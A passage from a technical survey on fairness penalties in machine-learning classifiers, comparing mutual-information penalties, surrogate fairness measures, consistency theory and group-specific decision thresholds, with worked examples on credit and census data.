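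The two programs also differ in whether the model receives S. The original can use it to shift one group's constant, but the networks that Buyl and colleagues trained did not receive it and could reach parity only by changing how they treated the other features. Raising women's scores by changing the weight on occupation, for example, also changes the scores of men in the same jobs. For the same gap, this is likely to reduce accuracy more than shifting a constant would, even though the penalty has the same formula.

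Penalty weights do not carry over between programs either. In 2012, Kamishima and colleagues needed η = 30 to bring the average gap on Adult near one point, while Liu and colleagues reached 0.7 points on Adult with a weight no greater than 1. The second result would be hard to explain if Liu and colleagues' code averaged both the prediction loss and the penalty over people. The mutual information in an unpenalised network's average scores is about 0.025 nats, so with a weight of 1, removing all of it would lower the penalty by at most 0.025, which would not offset a larger rise in prediction loss. Losing almost four points of accuracy probably raises prediction loss by more than that.

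A likelier explanation is that the code averages the prediction loss over each minibatch but sums the penalty. The batches for Adult held 1,024 people, so a weight of 0.05 would then act like η = 51 in the 2012 objective. This would also fit the results, in which the largest parity gaps remained on COMPAS, with batches of 32, and the smallest on census income, with batches of 4,096. The same nominal weight would be 128 times as strong on census income as on COMPAS.

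Batches of 32 also inflate the penalty. For counted decisions, the small-sample error is 0.016 nats, about the mutual information produced by the 17-point gap between racial groups in COMPAS. The error is smaller for average scores, but much of what the penalty removes may still be noise. Buyl and colleagues used batches of 4,096. When they computed one of their own penalties on batches of different sizes from the census data, small batches overstated it, and the average came close to the value for the full test set only at about 1,024 people or more.

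Measures of success also differ. Buyl and colleagues computed fairness from scores, which the remover equalises more easily than decisions. They also divided each group's difference by the overall average. A relative measure can indicate poor fairness even when the gap looks small. It would have done so for the original penalty on Adult in 2018, because the model trained with that penalty approved very few people.

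Measuring usefulness by AUROC can also hide a collapse towards refusing everybody, because the order of the scores may stay the same. Reporting each group's approval rate alongside the gap and the accuracy would reveal most such cases, but neither Liu and colleagues nor Han and colleagues included these rates in their published tables.

### Fair in training but not in testing

Even with exact estimates, a penalty controls the gap only among the training records. For a simple model, the true gap can still differ from the training gap because of sampling error. If a model trained on 700 people from the German credit data has a measured gap of zero, the standard error for the true gap is still about three points. With the roughly 34,000 training records that Monnier and colleagues used from Adult, the standard error is about half a point.

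Large networks can do worse because they can memorise individual records. If a network memorises every training label, its decisions on the training data equal the labels, so a penalty for equalized odds is zero and has no influence. The network will still make errors on new people, and nothing prevents these from falling mainly on one group. With a demographic parity penalty, a network could close the gap in approval rates on the training data by memorising a few women's records and approving them, which would do nothing for other women.

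Valeriia Cherepanova and colleagues reported this kind of failure in 2021. They trained large networks for face recognition and medical diagnosis with several fairness objectives, and found that the networks overfitted these objectives, with unintended side effects. Network size alone may not explain the failure, since Han and colleagues compared image networks with 12 million to 127 million weights and found no clear relation between size and fairness on test data.

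In 2025, Firas Laakom and colleagues derived bounds on how much a model's unfairness can differ between its training data and new data. The bounds use mutual information in a new way, to measure how much the trained model reveals about its training records. A model that retains little about individual records cannot, on average, be much fairer to the people in its training data than to others from the same population. This supports using large data sets and limiting how closely models fit them, but it does not show that the gap is small.

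For smaller networks trained on tabular data, overfitting seems to be a modest problem for demographic parity. Buyl and colleagues found the same trends on training and test records, with somewhat lower violations in training. The difference mattered most for criteria that condition on the network's own decisions, such as predictive parity, which requires favourable decisions to be correct equally often in each group. On the credit-card data, one penalty reduced violations of such criteria much more in training than in testing.

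Results from a random split also apply to future applicants only if they resemble past ones. Schelter and colleagues showed that test sets often do not represent even the people in the original data, because researchers drop incomplete records. In the part of Adult they used, 24% of people with complete records had high incomes, compared with 14% of those with missing values. Country of birth was missing four times as often for people who were not White. Dropping these records makes the test less realistic, since lenders have to deal with incomplete applications. In Schelter and colleagues' experiments, filling in the missing values did not significantly change the ratio between the groups' approval rates, but they did not test penalties of this kind.

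Parity can disappear when the population changes, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model approves 30% of men who work full time and 10% of other men, and 40% of women who work full time and 12% of other women. If 80% of men and 50% of women work full time, the model approves 26% of each sex, and the mutual information between sex and approval is zero. If the share of women in full-time work later rises to 70%, the model approves 31.6% of women and still 26% of men. Ding and colleagues found similar shifts in US census data. A model trained in one state could be more or less fair when tested in another.

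## When minimising a smooth penalty yields fair decisions, 2020 to 2026

Gradient methods need a smooth objective, so a developer who wants equal decisions across groups has to minimise a surrogate for the gap in decisions. In tests on unseen data, lowering the surrogate usually narrowed the gap, but the 2018 experiments had shown exceptions. From 2020, researchers worked out when lowering the surrogate reliably narrows the gap.

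### A constraint that a model can meet unfairly

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, examined methods that limit a relaxed version of the parity gap. The simplest relaxation is the difference between the groups' average raw scores. A raw score is a signed number, such as the log-odds in logistic regression, and people who score above zero get a favourable decision. Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues used this relaxation in 2017, and Michele Donini and colleagues used it in 2018. It is linear in the scores, which makes training a convex problem for many models.

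Suppose ten men and ten women apply for loans. Six men have a raw score of 1 and four have −1. One woman has a score of 1 and nine have −1. The bank approves 60% of the men and 10% of the women, and the average scores are 0.2 and −0.8. If the approved woman's score rises from 1 to 11, the women's average also becomes 0.2 and the relaxed gap falls to zero. But no decision has changed, so the real gap is still 50 percentage points. If she would repay, the higher score also lowers the prediction loss.

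The relaxed gap also doesn't change when a constant is added to every score. In the example, adding 1.5 to every score approves everybody, which makes the real gap zero, while subtracting 1.5 approves only the one woman, which makes it ten points in women's favour. The relaxed gap is zero in both cases.

A flexible model can easily change a few scores without affecting the rest. Lohaus and colleagues trained kernel classifiers, which can draw very irregular boundaries between the classes, on 1,000 records from Adult. When they penalised complexity only weakly, tightening the limit on the relaxed gap had no effect on the real gap. Tightening the limit helped only with simpler models.

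The prejudice remover is less sensitive to outliers because it averages probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. In the example, the men's average probability is 0.55 and the women's is 0.34. The extreme score raised the women's average by less than three percentage points. The penalty still detects a gap, but measures it as 20 points instead of 50.

Closer approximations can fail too. Yongkai Wu and colleagues proposed limiting the parity gap from both sides, with a convex upper bound and a concave lower bound. Lohaus and colleagues found that on their example data, no model could satisfy both limits unless the developer allowed a gap of more than 1.13 in each direction. Since a parity gap cannot exceed 1, limits that loose guaranteed nothing about its size.

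Their own method, SearchFair, adds a signed surrogate for the gap in decisions between groups to the prediction loss. A small weight on the surrogate leaves one group ahead, and a large weight puts the other ahead. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the actual gap changes continuously with the weight, so it must be zero somewhere in between. SearchFair finds that point by repeatedly halving the interval and measuring the actual gap, not the surrogate. Mutual information has no sign, so a stronger penalty would not push the other group ahead, and the search would have no sign change to locate.

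SearchFair and one existing method, which uses nonconvex optimisation, reliably reached small fairness gaps on six data sets. For demographic parity on Adult, however, every method that succeeded predicted the same outcome for almost everyone, so a guarantee that a fair model exists does not ensure that the model is useful.

### The surrogate-fairness gap

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, gave the discrepancy a name and a formula. Let φ be the function that replaces the decision. The surrogate-fairness gap is

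actual gap − surrogate gap = average of (decision − φ) in group 1 − average of (decision − φ) in group 0

A poor approximation therefore does no harm if it is equally poor for both groups. In the loan example, the discrepancy is 50 points for the linear surrogate and 30 points for the ordinary logistic score.

People with extreme scores make the problem worse when φ is unbounded. Yao and colleagues found unusually large scores for 5% to 8% of people in Adult and COMPAS, nearly all of whom received positive predictions, and for fewer than 1% of people in the bank marketing data.

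Their first remedy is a steeper logistic curve, 1/(1 + exp(−wf)), with w > 0. With w = 5, raw scores of 1 and −1 become 0.993 and 0.007, and the surrogate gap in the loan example is 49 points instead of 20. If w is too large, the slope is almost zero for everyone whose score is not close to the threshold, as it is with a narrow bandwidth in the kernel method.

Yao and colleagues state that if every surrogate value lies within γ of the correct 0 or 1, and the surrogate gap is at most ε, then the actual gap is at most ε/2 + γ. This bound is too low. For example, when γ is 0.2, a quarter of one group could have a surrogate value of 0.8 and the rest almost 0, while everyone in the other group has 0.2. Both groups average 0.2, so ε is almost zero and the bound is about 0.2, but the approval rates are 25% and 0%, a gap of 0.25.

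A correct bound takes two lines. If the approval rates are r₁ and r₀, the first group's average is at least (1 − γ)r₁ and the second group's is at most γ + (1 − γ)r₀. Subtracting gives

r₁ − r₀ ≤ (ε + γ) / (1 − γ)

which is exactly 25% in the example. The correction is minor when γ is small, and the conclusion survives: a bounded surrogate close to 0 or 1 for everyone does control the gap in decisions. Yao and colleagues also allow for some exceptions, with an extra term that grows with their number and is smallest when the groups are equally large. But γ depends on the trained model's scores. Once those are available, a developer can simply count the decisions, an objection that Lohaus and colleagues had raised against an earlier bound by Donini and colleagues.

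The second remedy, the balanced surrogate, multiplies one group's average by a factor chosen to make the surrogate gap equal the actual gap. Training then continues with that factor, which is recalculated until it settles. In the loan example, the factor for the women is (0.546 − 0.5)/0.342, or 0.135, with ordinary logistic scores. With linear scores, it would be (0.2 − 0.5)/0.2, or −1.5. The method rejects negative factors and returns to the unmodified surrogate, so it would not help in this case, where the linear surrogate fails completely.

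On Adult, COMPAS and the bank data, the steeper curve gave smaller gaps and less variation between runs than three unbounded surrogates. Balancing narrowed the gaps for the unbounded surrogates but sometimes slightly widened them for bounded ones.

### Hard constraints on a steep surrogate

A small surrogate gap is of little use if training does not reach it. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) therefore puts a bounded surrogate into an explicit constraint. The optimiser minimises the prediction loss subject to a stated limit on the surrogate, so the developer does not have to choose a penalty weight.

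Besides the logistic curve they used a "smoothed step". It starts from

φ(t) = min{max{0, t + 0.5}, 1}

where t is the model's output minus the threshold, and rounds the two corners by replacing max(z, 0) with ½(z + √(z² + μ)) for a small μ. Multiplying t by a scale α makes either curve steeper.

Their main constraint follows the four-fifths rule in US employment law. It requires each group's approval rate to be at least δ times the other's, and δ = 0.8 gives the rule itself. They trained a neural network on Adult and a linear model on records of about 20,800 law students, using a method that solves a sequence of simpler constrained problems.

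Without scaling, the logistic surrogate missed the requested ratio by a wide margin, probably because its range was too narrow. The models output probabilities, so with a threshold of 0.5, t lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the logistic curve maps it to values between 0.38 and 0.62. The ratio of any two averages is then at least 0.61, so every possible model satisfies a limit of δ = 0.6. The unscaled smoothed step is almost the same as the probability itself, and it came close to the requested ratio. With α = 50, both surrogates matched the requested ratio almost exactly.

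At δ = 0.8, the network's accuracy on Adult was 81.4%. When Khatti and colleagues added a second fairness constraint, the network met both to within 0.001, but its accuracy fell to 75.7% (69.3% for men and 88.8% for women). A model that refused everybody would be about as accurate, at roughly 76% overall, 70% for men and 89% for women. It would also satisfy the ratio constraint, because zero is at least 0.8 times zero. But the constraint rules out the partial collapse seen with the original prejudice remover, which approved about 7% of men and 1% of women.

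Khatti and colleagues also compared constraints with a penalty on the squared surrogate gap. On the law data, a stronger penalty did not always make the model fairer, and it reduced accuracy more than constraints did. They attribute this to the optimisation becoming harder. The comparison is inexact because the penalty targets the difference between approval rates, while the constraint targets their ratio. The main results are for the training records, though they report similar figures for test records.

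### Fisher consistency and calibration

Another approach is to ask whether minimising the whole smooth objective gives the right decisions, even if its fairness term measures the gap poorly. Song, Yang and colleagues developed this theory in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (November 2026).

For demographic parity with equal costs for both kinds of error, the objective they want to minimise amounts to

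½ × error rate + η q(1 − q)(r₁ − r₀)

where q is the share of people in group 1, and r₁ and r₀ are the groups' approval rates. The gap has a sign, so the term always favours group 0, and too large an η reverses the gap.

A smooth objective is Fisher consistent if the model that minimises it over the whole population makes the same decisions as the best rule for the original objective. This assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. Calibration also bounds how far a model's value on the original objective can be from the best value, given how far its value on the smooth objective is from the minimum.

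Logistic loss with a linear fairness term, the combination that Zafar and colleagues used, shows how consistency works. For people with the same features, let p be the chance of a favourable outcome and s the chance of belonging to group 1. The best rule accepts them if p − ½ exceeds η(s − q). Their contribution to the smooth objective, as a function of their raw score f, has a slope at f = 0 of

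½ − p + η(s − q)

The first two terms come from the logistic loss and the last comes from the fairness penalty. The function is convex, so its minimum lies above zero if and only if this slope is negative, which is exactly when the best rule accepts.

Song and colleagues generalise the argument to other losses. Let a and b be the prediction losses for people with favourable and unfavourable outcomes, and c and d the fairness losses for groups 1 and 0, which the objective multiplies by η and subtracts. If the combined function is strictly convex, consistency requires three conditions on the slopes at zero, and nothing else:

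a′(0) < b′(0)

a′(0) − b′(0) = c′(0) − d′(0)

½a′(0) + ½b′(0) = η[q c′(0) + (1 − q)d′(0)]

The first condition makes higher scores better for people with favourable outcomes than for the rest. The second puts the two losses on the same scale, and has no counterpart in ordinary classification. The third puts the boundary between acceptance and refusal in the right place. In the logistic example the slopes are −½, ½, q − 1 and q, and all three conditions hold. Doubling c and d would break the second condition, but the resulting decisions would be exactly right for a weight of 2η. The second condition therefore serves more to fix the meaning of η than to prevent unfairness.

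Similar conditions apply to equal opportunity. The table lists the pairs of losses that Song and colleagues verified. The hinge loss, used in support vector machines, is zero once a score is far enough on the correct side of the boundary. The exponential loss is used in boosting. The last column bounds how far the original objective is above its minimum when the smooth one is e above its own. The last three bounds are for versions that weight both outcomes and both groups equally.

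| Prediction loss | Fairness loss | Criterion | Model receives S | Bound on the excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Linear | Demographic parity | No | √(e/2) |
| Logistic | Logistic | Demographic parity | Yes | √((1 − η)e) |
| Hinge | Linear | Equal opportunity | No | e |
| Exponential | Linear | Equal opportunity | Yes | √(20e/19), if η ≤ P(Y=1) |

The linear surrogate passes this test, although Lohaus and colleagues had shown that it can fail badly. Both results are correct, because minimising the complete objective for a given η can still give the best decisions for that η even though a linear gap of zero is not reliable evidence that decisions are fair. The developer then has to choose η by measuring the actual gap in decisions, as SearchFair does.

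Calibration does not limit the gap very tightly either. With q = 2/3 and η = 0.3, the gap has a weight of 0.067 in the original objective. A model whose objective value is only 0.01 above the best could therefore match the best model's error rate yet have a gap 15 percentage points wider.

### When the linear term has no minimum

The theory applies only if the smooth objective has a minimum, which a linear fairness term can prevent. With logistic loss, p − η(s − q) must lie strictly between 0 and 1 for everyone. Suppose a person's features reveal that he is a man, men are group 1, q is 2/3 and η is 0.3. His p must then exceed 0.1. Otherwise, lowering his score always improves the objective, so the score falls without limit. Refusing him is still the right decision, but in a model whose weights are shared between people, such extreme scores can distort other decisions. Data such as Adult,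 where the "relationship" field reveals sex and some men are very unlikely to have high incomes, can easily violate this condition.

Song and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with 20,000 people and 20 repetitions. The excess in the original objective was smallest when the training settings met the conditions, and it rose steeply once η passed 1.18, the largest value for which a minimum exists. A second simulation, with exponential loss and equal opportunity, also gave its best results when the settings met the conditions. The tests were easy in that the models received the true probabilities as inputs, and in the logistic test they needed only a weighted sum of two of them to reproduce the best rule. Changing a setting also made the training objective differ from the one used for evaluation, so worse results were almost inevitable.

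The real-data example uses 150,000 consumer credit records, of which 6.7% show serious delinquency within two years. S is whether the borrower is under 25, and the model does not receive it. A support vector machine that weighted a missed delinquency four times as heavily as a false alarm had an equal opportunity gap of 12.7 points. At η = 0.9 the gap was 0.15 points, and the cost-weighted error barely changed, from 0.0401 to 0.0399. At η = 2 the gap was 48.9 points in the opposite direction. Logistic regression gave a similar curve, with a gap of 0.5 points at η = 0.4.

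The near-zero gap is less precise than it looks because only about 217 delinquent borrowers in the data were under 25. If the model detects 36% of them, which was its overall detection rate before the fairness term was added, the standard error of the under-25 rate is 3.3 percentage points. Song and colleagues also chose η = 0.9 using the same results they report. Overall performance fell little partly because under-25s make up 1.4% of borrowers, so even large changes for them hardly affect the total.

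The choice of outcome matters more. Y = 1 means delinquency here, so the criterion requires the model to detect the same share of future delinquents in both age groups. It does not limit how often the model wrongly flags young people who would repay. The fairness term worked by raising young borrowers' risk scores, which would tend to make such errors more common.

### Mutual information falls outside the theory

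These theorems do not cover mutual-information penalties. They apply only when the fairness term is a sum of one loss per person and stands in for a linear function of the groups' approval rates. Mutual information is a nonlinear function of those rates, and the effect of one person's score on it depends on everyone else's scores.

The slope of the prejudice remover's penalty with respect to a score is the same for everyone in a group, so at any one moment in training the penalty acts like a linear term in the scores, but its weight shrinks as the groups' average scores converge. The weight's final value depends on average scores, not on decisions, so this process can be expected to approach model-based independence at most. By the bound above, computing the mutual information from a steeper curve would bring the result closer to actual independence.

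### Why a finite penalty weight leaves a gap

Even a perfect surrogate would leave some dependence. The first section showed this for a quadratic prediction loss, but it holds more generally. Let g be the gap in average scores, and suppose only that the prediction loss falls at a rate c as the gap opens from zero, the usual case when the unpenalised model has a gap. The mutual information is about kg², where k = q(1 − q) / (2m(1 − m)) and m is the overall average score, so near zero, training minimises

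−cg + ηkg²

up to a constant. Setting the slope to zero gives

g = c / (2ηk)

Doubling η halves the remaining gap and cuts the remaining mutual information to a quarter, but neither reaches zero.

A penalty on the absolute gap can instead make the gap exactly zero. The objective near zero becomes −cg + η|g|, so once η exceeds c, any gap raises the objective. The square root of the mutual information is roughly proportional to the absolute gap, so penalising the root would have the same effect. Xu's rescaling of the penalty's gradient, which keeps the penalty strong as the dependence shrinks, works in a similar way.

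The table compares the options using the rough quadratic model of the prediction loss from the first section. The unpenalised gap is 19 points, c is 0.1, and k is 0.614, the value for Adult. Gaps are in percentage points, and a negative gap favours the other group.

| Penalty | η = 0.05 | η = 0.1 | η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 17.0 | 15.4 | 13.0 |
| Square root of mutual information | 11.6 | 4.1 | 0 |
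| Absolute gap | 9.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Signed gap | 9.5 | 0 | −19.0 |

With mutual information, the gap is still 5.7 points at η = 1 and 0.8 points at η = 10. The signed gap overshoots as it does in the credit data.

The slope of the absolute gap penalty jumps from −η to η at zero, so gradient descent with fixed steps keeps crossing zero. Mutual information is smooth at zero, which makes training steadier but is also why the gap never closes.

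An explicit constraint removes the need to choose a penalty weight. The developer sets the largest acceptable gap, and the optimiser finds the weight needed to enforce it. The two approaches are closely related for a model that can represent any decision rule. Song and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Aditya Menon and Robert Williamson that every limit on the parity gap then corresponds to some weight on the signed gap. In neural networks, local minima can break this correspondence. The constrained quantity must also be close to the real gap. Requiring equal average scores would remove the difference in averages that a finite η leaves, but the groups with equal averages and a 50-point gap in decisions would still meet that requirement.

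## Penalties compared with thresholds set after training, 2018 to 2026

A bank can avoid surrogates by training its model for accuracy alone and then choosing a separate threshold for each group. Thresholds act directly on decisions, so the bank can count approvals and adjust the thresholds until the gap in approval rates closes. Kamishima and colleagues' 2018 versions of this method were more accurate than their penalties at almost the same gap. Other researchers have since explained why thresholds are so hard to outperform and when a bank can't use them.

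### The best rule under a parity penalty

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived the best possible decision rule for a given weight on the parity gap, and Song and colleagues restated it in 2026. The objective is the one from the previous section:

½ × error rate + η q(1 − q)(r₁ − r₀)

where q is the share of people in group 1, and r₁ and r₀ are the groups' approval rates.

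Consider everyone who has the same features. Let p be their chance of a favourable outcome and s their chance of belonging to group 1. Refusing such a person is wrong with probability p and approving them is wrong with probability 1 − p, so approval changes the first term by ½ − p. It also raises r₁ in proportion to s/q and r₀ in proportion to (1 − s)/(1 − q). The difference between these two is (s − q) / [q(1 − q)], so approval changes the second term by η(s − q). The best rule approves whenever the two changes add up to less than zero, which means

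p > ½ + η(s − q)

If the bank knows S, then s is 1 or 0, so each group has one fixed threshold and the two thresholds are η apart. With men as group 1, q = 2/3 and η = 0.3, men need a probability of 0.6 and women need 0.3.

Parity lowers accuracy only through the people whose decisions change. If a man with a 55% chance of repaying would get a loan without the penalty but is refused with it, the chance of a wrong decision about him rises from 45% to 55%. Parity therefore lowers accuracy only a little when many people are close to the ordinary threshold.

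For equal opportunity, the correction multiplies p, because the gap counts only people with favourable outcomes. The bank approves if

p × [1 − η(s₁ − q₁) / P(Y=1)] > ½

where s₁ and q₁ are s and q among people with favourable outcomes. With the proportions in Adult and η = 0.1, men would need a probability of 0.53 and women 0.37.

The same reasoning extends to a penalty on the mutual information between decisions and S. If the objective is half the error rate plus η I(Ŷ;S), the threshold for group s is

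½ + η { ln[r_s/(1 − r_s)] − ln[r/(1 − r)] }

where r is the overall approval rate. The expression in braces is the slope of the 2012 penalty, with approval rates in place of average scores. If η = 0.5 and training ends with approval rates of 24% for men and 16% for women, the thresholds are 0.58 and 0.32. A prejudice remover that worked perfectly on decisions would thus arrive at group thresholds. The original version can represent them through its separate constant for each group.

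### When the model cannot use S

Many models do not receive S at prediction time. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) calls these models group-blind and models that use S group-aware. A group-blind model can still follow the best rule, but it has to estimate s from the other features. In effect, it takes p and subtracts η times the estimated probability of belonging to group 1.

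Suppose the only feature is a person's job, and that p depends on the job but not on sex. In one job 90% of the applicants are men, and in another 30% are. With q = 2/3 and η = 0.3 as before, the rules are:

| Applicant | p | Threshold, S known | Threshold, S unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, job with 90% men | 0.55 | 0.60, refused | 0.57, refused |
| Woman, job with 90% men | 0.55 | 0.30, approved | 0.57, refused |
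| Man, job with 30% men | 0.45 | 0.60, refused | 0.39, approved |
| Woman, job with 30% men | 0.45 | 0.30, approved | 0.39, approved |

Without S, the bank refuses the woman who is more likely to repay and approves the one who is less likely to, and it does the same with the two men. This is still the best rule for a bank that can't use S and wants this balance of accuracy and parity.

Menon and Williamson turned the formula into a simple method. A developer fits one logistic regression to predict the outcome and another to predict S, then combines them, so changing η requires no retraining. On the German credit data, with age above or below 25 as S, the method was generally competitive with a constraint on average raw scores and made fewer errors at the strictest fairness levels. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the rule to several sensitive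 features. It shows that a developer can reach the best rule either by post-processing or by giving each person's errors their own weight during training.

Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, studied predictions of amounts, such as salaries, for two groups. If the model can use the sensitive attribute S, the best prediction that satisfies parity preserves the original order of people within each group. If the model cannot use S, the best such prediction relies on an estimate of S and in general changes that order.

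They also found that a stricter bank may approve someone whom a more lenient bank refuses. If the basic threshold is 0.50 and parity requires η = 0.1, the threshold for applicants in the job with 30% men is 0.46, so those with p = 0.45 are refused. If the bank raises the basic threshold to 0.55 and parity then requires η = 0.3, the threshold for these applicants falls to 0.44 and they get the loan.

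### Hiring by hair length

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, showed the practical consequences of such reordering. They criticised methods that use S in training but produce a group-blind model, and cited the 2011 prejudice remover as an example, although the 2012 version needs S for every prediction. The criticism does apply to the neural versions that do not take S as an input.

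Their example is a simulated company with 2,000 job applicants, half of them women. Women have an average of 5 years of work experience and men have 11. Past managers looked only at experience, and an applicant's chance of being hired passed 50% at 10.2 years. These settings imply that they hired about 54% of the men and 15% of the women. The data also include hair length, which played no part in hiring but is greater on average for women. (The paper's printed formulas give the longer hair to the group with more experience, contrary to its text.)

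Lipton and colleagues trained a classifier on 70% of the records, using the constraint on average raw scores that Zafar and colleagues had proposed. On the remaining records, the classifier selected women at 105% of the rate for men by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women because of their hair, although they had more than 12 years of experience and past managers would have hired them. It also selected several men with too little experience because they had long hair.

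Group thresholds avoid this problem. They are also the most accurate way to meet any limit on the difference or ratio between approval rates, provided that the bank knows the true probabilities of repayment. If the bank approves a woman with a 40% chance of repaying and refuses one with a 60% chance, swapping the two decisions raises the expected number of correct decisions from 0.8 to 1.2 and leaves both groups' approval rates the same. So whatever share of each group the bank approves, the best rule is to approve the people most likely to repay, which is what a threshold does. The bank can also refuse to raise the disadvantaged group's threshold, so that nobody in that group loses a loan.

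If the features reveal S exactly, as "husband" and "wife" do in Adult, a flexible group-blind model can infer S and apply the same group-specific thresholds. Lipton and colleagues point out that developers then have an incentive to add features that predict S but not the outcome, because these would make the group-blind model work better.

They also used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Faculty had accepted men and women at almost the same rate, so the researchers simulated discrimination by changing 25% of the accepted women's labels to rejections. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance. In the test half of the data, the constraint changed 43 acceptances to rejections, including those of five women whose other features resembled men's. It raised women's acceptance rate from 71.4% to 77.6% of men's, but could not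 raise it further. Thresholds reached only 78.3% at the same accuracy, but they could reach almost exact parity while losing less than one more percentage point of accuracy.

The differences were larger on public data. The table gives one group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other's, so 100 means the rates are equal. The last column uses thresholds that give the same accuracy as the constrained model.

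| Data and S | No constraint | Constraint | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 31 | 29 | 52.9 |
| Bank marketing, marital status | 82 | 102 | 100.3 |
| Credit-card default, sex | 88 | 85 | 100.0 |
| Employees leaving, marital status | 65 | 69 | 100.4 |
| Customers leaving, marital status | 49 | 84 | 100.2 |

Part of this advantage arises because the constraint uses average raw scores, which are a weak surrogate. On Adult and the credit-card data, the constraint left the groups further apart than before. A better surrogate would reduce the advantage, but by the argument above, no group-blind method can beat thresholds based on accurate probabilities.

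### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether this advantage holds in practice for equalized odds. They argue that earlier comparisons were flawed because researchers often applied thresholds to a less accurate model than the one their own method produced, and because they required the thresholds to make error rates exactly equal while allowing other methods some difference.

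A fair comparison of two methods has to separate the quality of a model's scores from how those scores are turned into decisions. Suppose a penalised model has 80% accuracy and a largest gap in error rates between groups of 5 points, while an ordinary model has 82% accuracy and a gap of 30 points. Neither is better on both measures. Cruz and Hardt "unprocess" the penalised model by choosing new group thresholds for accuracy alone. This keeps the model's scores but removes the fairness method's effect on its decisions. If its accuracy rises only to 81%, the ordinary model has the better scores. One can then set thresholds on the ordinary model that allow a gap of 5 points and compare the result with the original penalised model.

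The best thresholds for a chosen gap between groups can be found by plotting each group's possible pairs of error rates. Each threshold gives one point, and choosing at random between two thresholds can give any point on the line between their points. A linear program, which minimises a weighted sum under linear limits, then picks one point per group to minimise total error while keeping every two groups within the chosen gap. Allowing a small gap often makes random decisions unnecessary.

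Cruz and Hardt used five prediction tasks from US census surveys and one from a survey of medical expenditure, with between 49,000 and 2.3 million records each. They ran the census tasks with four racial groups and again with the two largest, making 11 scenarios. In each scenario, they trained 1,000 models, using 50 random settings for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. They then "unprocessed" every model by choosing the thresholds for each group that gave the highest accuracy on validation data, with no fairness constraint. They kept the most accurate unprocessed model and set new thresholds on its scores for a series of allowed gaps in error rates between groups.

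On the test data, this one model with different thresholds matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within 95% confidence intervals. The thresholds took seconds to compute once the scores were available, while one of the best methods that act during training took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

However, ordinary training did not always give the best starting point, since a model trained with a fairness method produced the most accurate scores in three of the five main census tasks. Cruz and Hardt suggest that these methods may have benefited from using more computation. With only two racial groups, there was also little for any method to improve, because the selected model's error-rate gap before any correction was below 10 points on four of the five census tasks and below one point on two of them. Results on the medical data were very imprecise.

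Cruz and Hardt did not test the prejudice remover or any other mutual-information penalty, so their study is indirect evidence about them. The reason for the result should still apply, because Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that thresholds on nearly perfect scores are nearly optimal for equalized odds. Cruz and Hardt think that methods such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, come close to perfect scores on tabular data. They did not test images or text, and they acknowledge constructed examples in which thresholds are not the best choice.

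### What thresholds cannot do

The most practical objection to these thresholds is that a bank must know each applicant's group to apply them. Defrance and colleagues say that using S for every prediction is often infeasible, partly for reasons of privacy. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, give the example of asking people for their ethnicity before calculating a credit score. This objection favours group-blind penalties, although they cause the reordering that Lipton and colleagues described. The original prejudice remover is open to the same objection because it also needs each applicant's group.

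The law may also forbid group thresholds. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act gave rise to two concepts of employment discrimination. Disparate treatment covers decisions based explicitly on a protected characteristic, as well as intentional discrimination through substitutes for it. Disparate impact covers neutral-looking practices that put a group at an unjustified disadvantage. Lipton and colleagues write that using S only in training, to design a rule that does not use it, fits the Supreme Court's ruling in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. In that case, a city had discarded the results of a promotion test after seeing how they differed by race.

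Lipton and colleagues doubt that a group-blind model deserves better legal standing if it reconstructs the sensitive attribute S from other features. Divol and Gaucher likewise describe the best group-blind rule as indirect disparate treatment. Lipton and colleagues distinguish disparate treatment as a legal concept from the technical fact that a model uses S, and they say the legal status of such use is debated. A developer can't settle the legal question by choosing one algorithm over another.

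Thresholds also can't improve a poor score. Suppose a bank's credit score contains no information about which women will repay. Any threshold then approves women who would repay and women who would default at the same rate. Equalized odds requires the same rates for men, so the bank would have to ignore the score for men too, even though it works well for them. A penalty would help only if the features contained information about women that ordinary training had missed. Collecting better features is the more direct remedy.

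Thresholds set after training do not change the score itself, which matters if a loan officer sees the score and makes the final decision. Defrance and colleagues note that a person is especially likely to make the final decision when the stakes are high. Their benchmark includes both the neural prejudice remover and Cruz and Hardt's thresholds, but the remover is designed to equalise scores and the thresholds to equalise decisions. Thresholds also leave a network's hidden representation unchanged, so it keeps all its information about S.

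### Turning a penalty into post-processing

Ţifrea and colleagues found a way to combine a penalty with a finished model. Their method, FRAPPÉ, leaves the original model alone and trains a small correction T that depends on the features:

new log-odds = original log-odds + T(x)

The correction does not need S at prediction time. Training minimises

average difference between new and original predictions + η × fairness penalty

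and any penalty will do, including the prejudice remover's.

For logistic regression, they proved that this gives the same result as training with the penalty from the start. The reason is a property of the ordinary model. Its weights minimise the prediction loss, so the slope of the loss there is zero, which means that for every feature, the sum over people of (score − outcome) × feature is zero. One can therefore replace the true outcomes with the original scores when calculating how much any other weights would raise the loss. The rise turns out to be exactly the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the new predictions:

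loss(new) − loss(original) = average of KL(original prediction, new prediction)

The original loss is a constant, so the two objectives have the same minimum for every η. This requires the original weights to minimise the loss exactly, without an added L2 term. The second stage does not use true labels, so it can include records that lack them. Starting from a trained model does not remove the penalty's difficulties, such as its local minima or its reliance on average scores.

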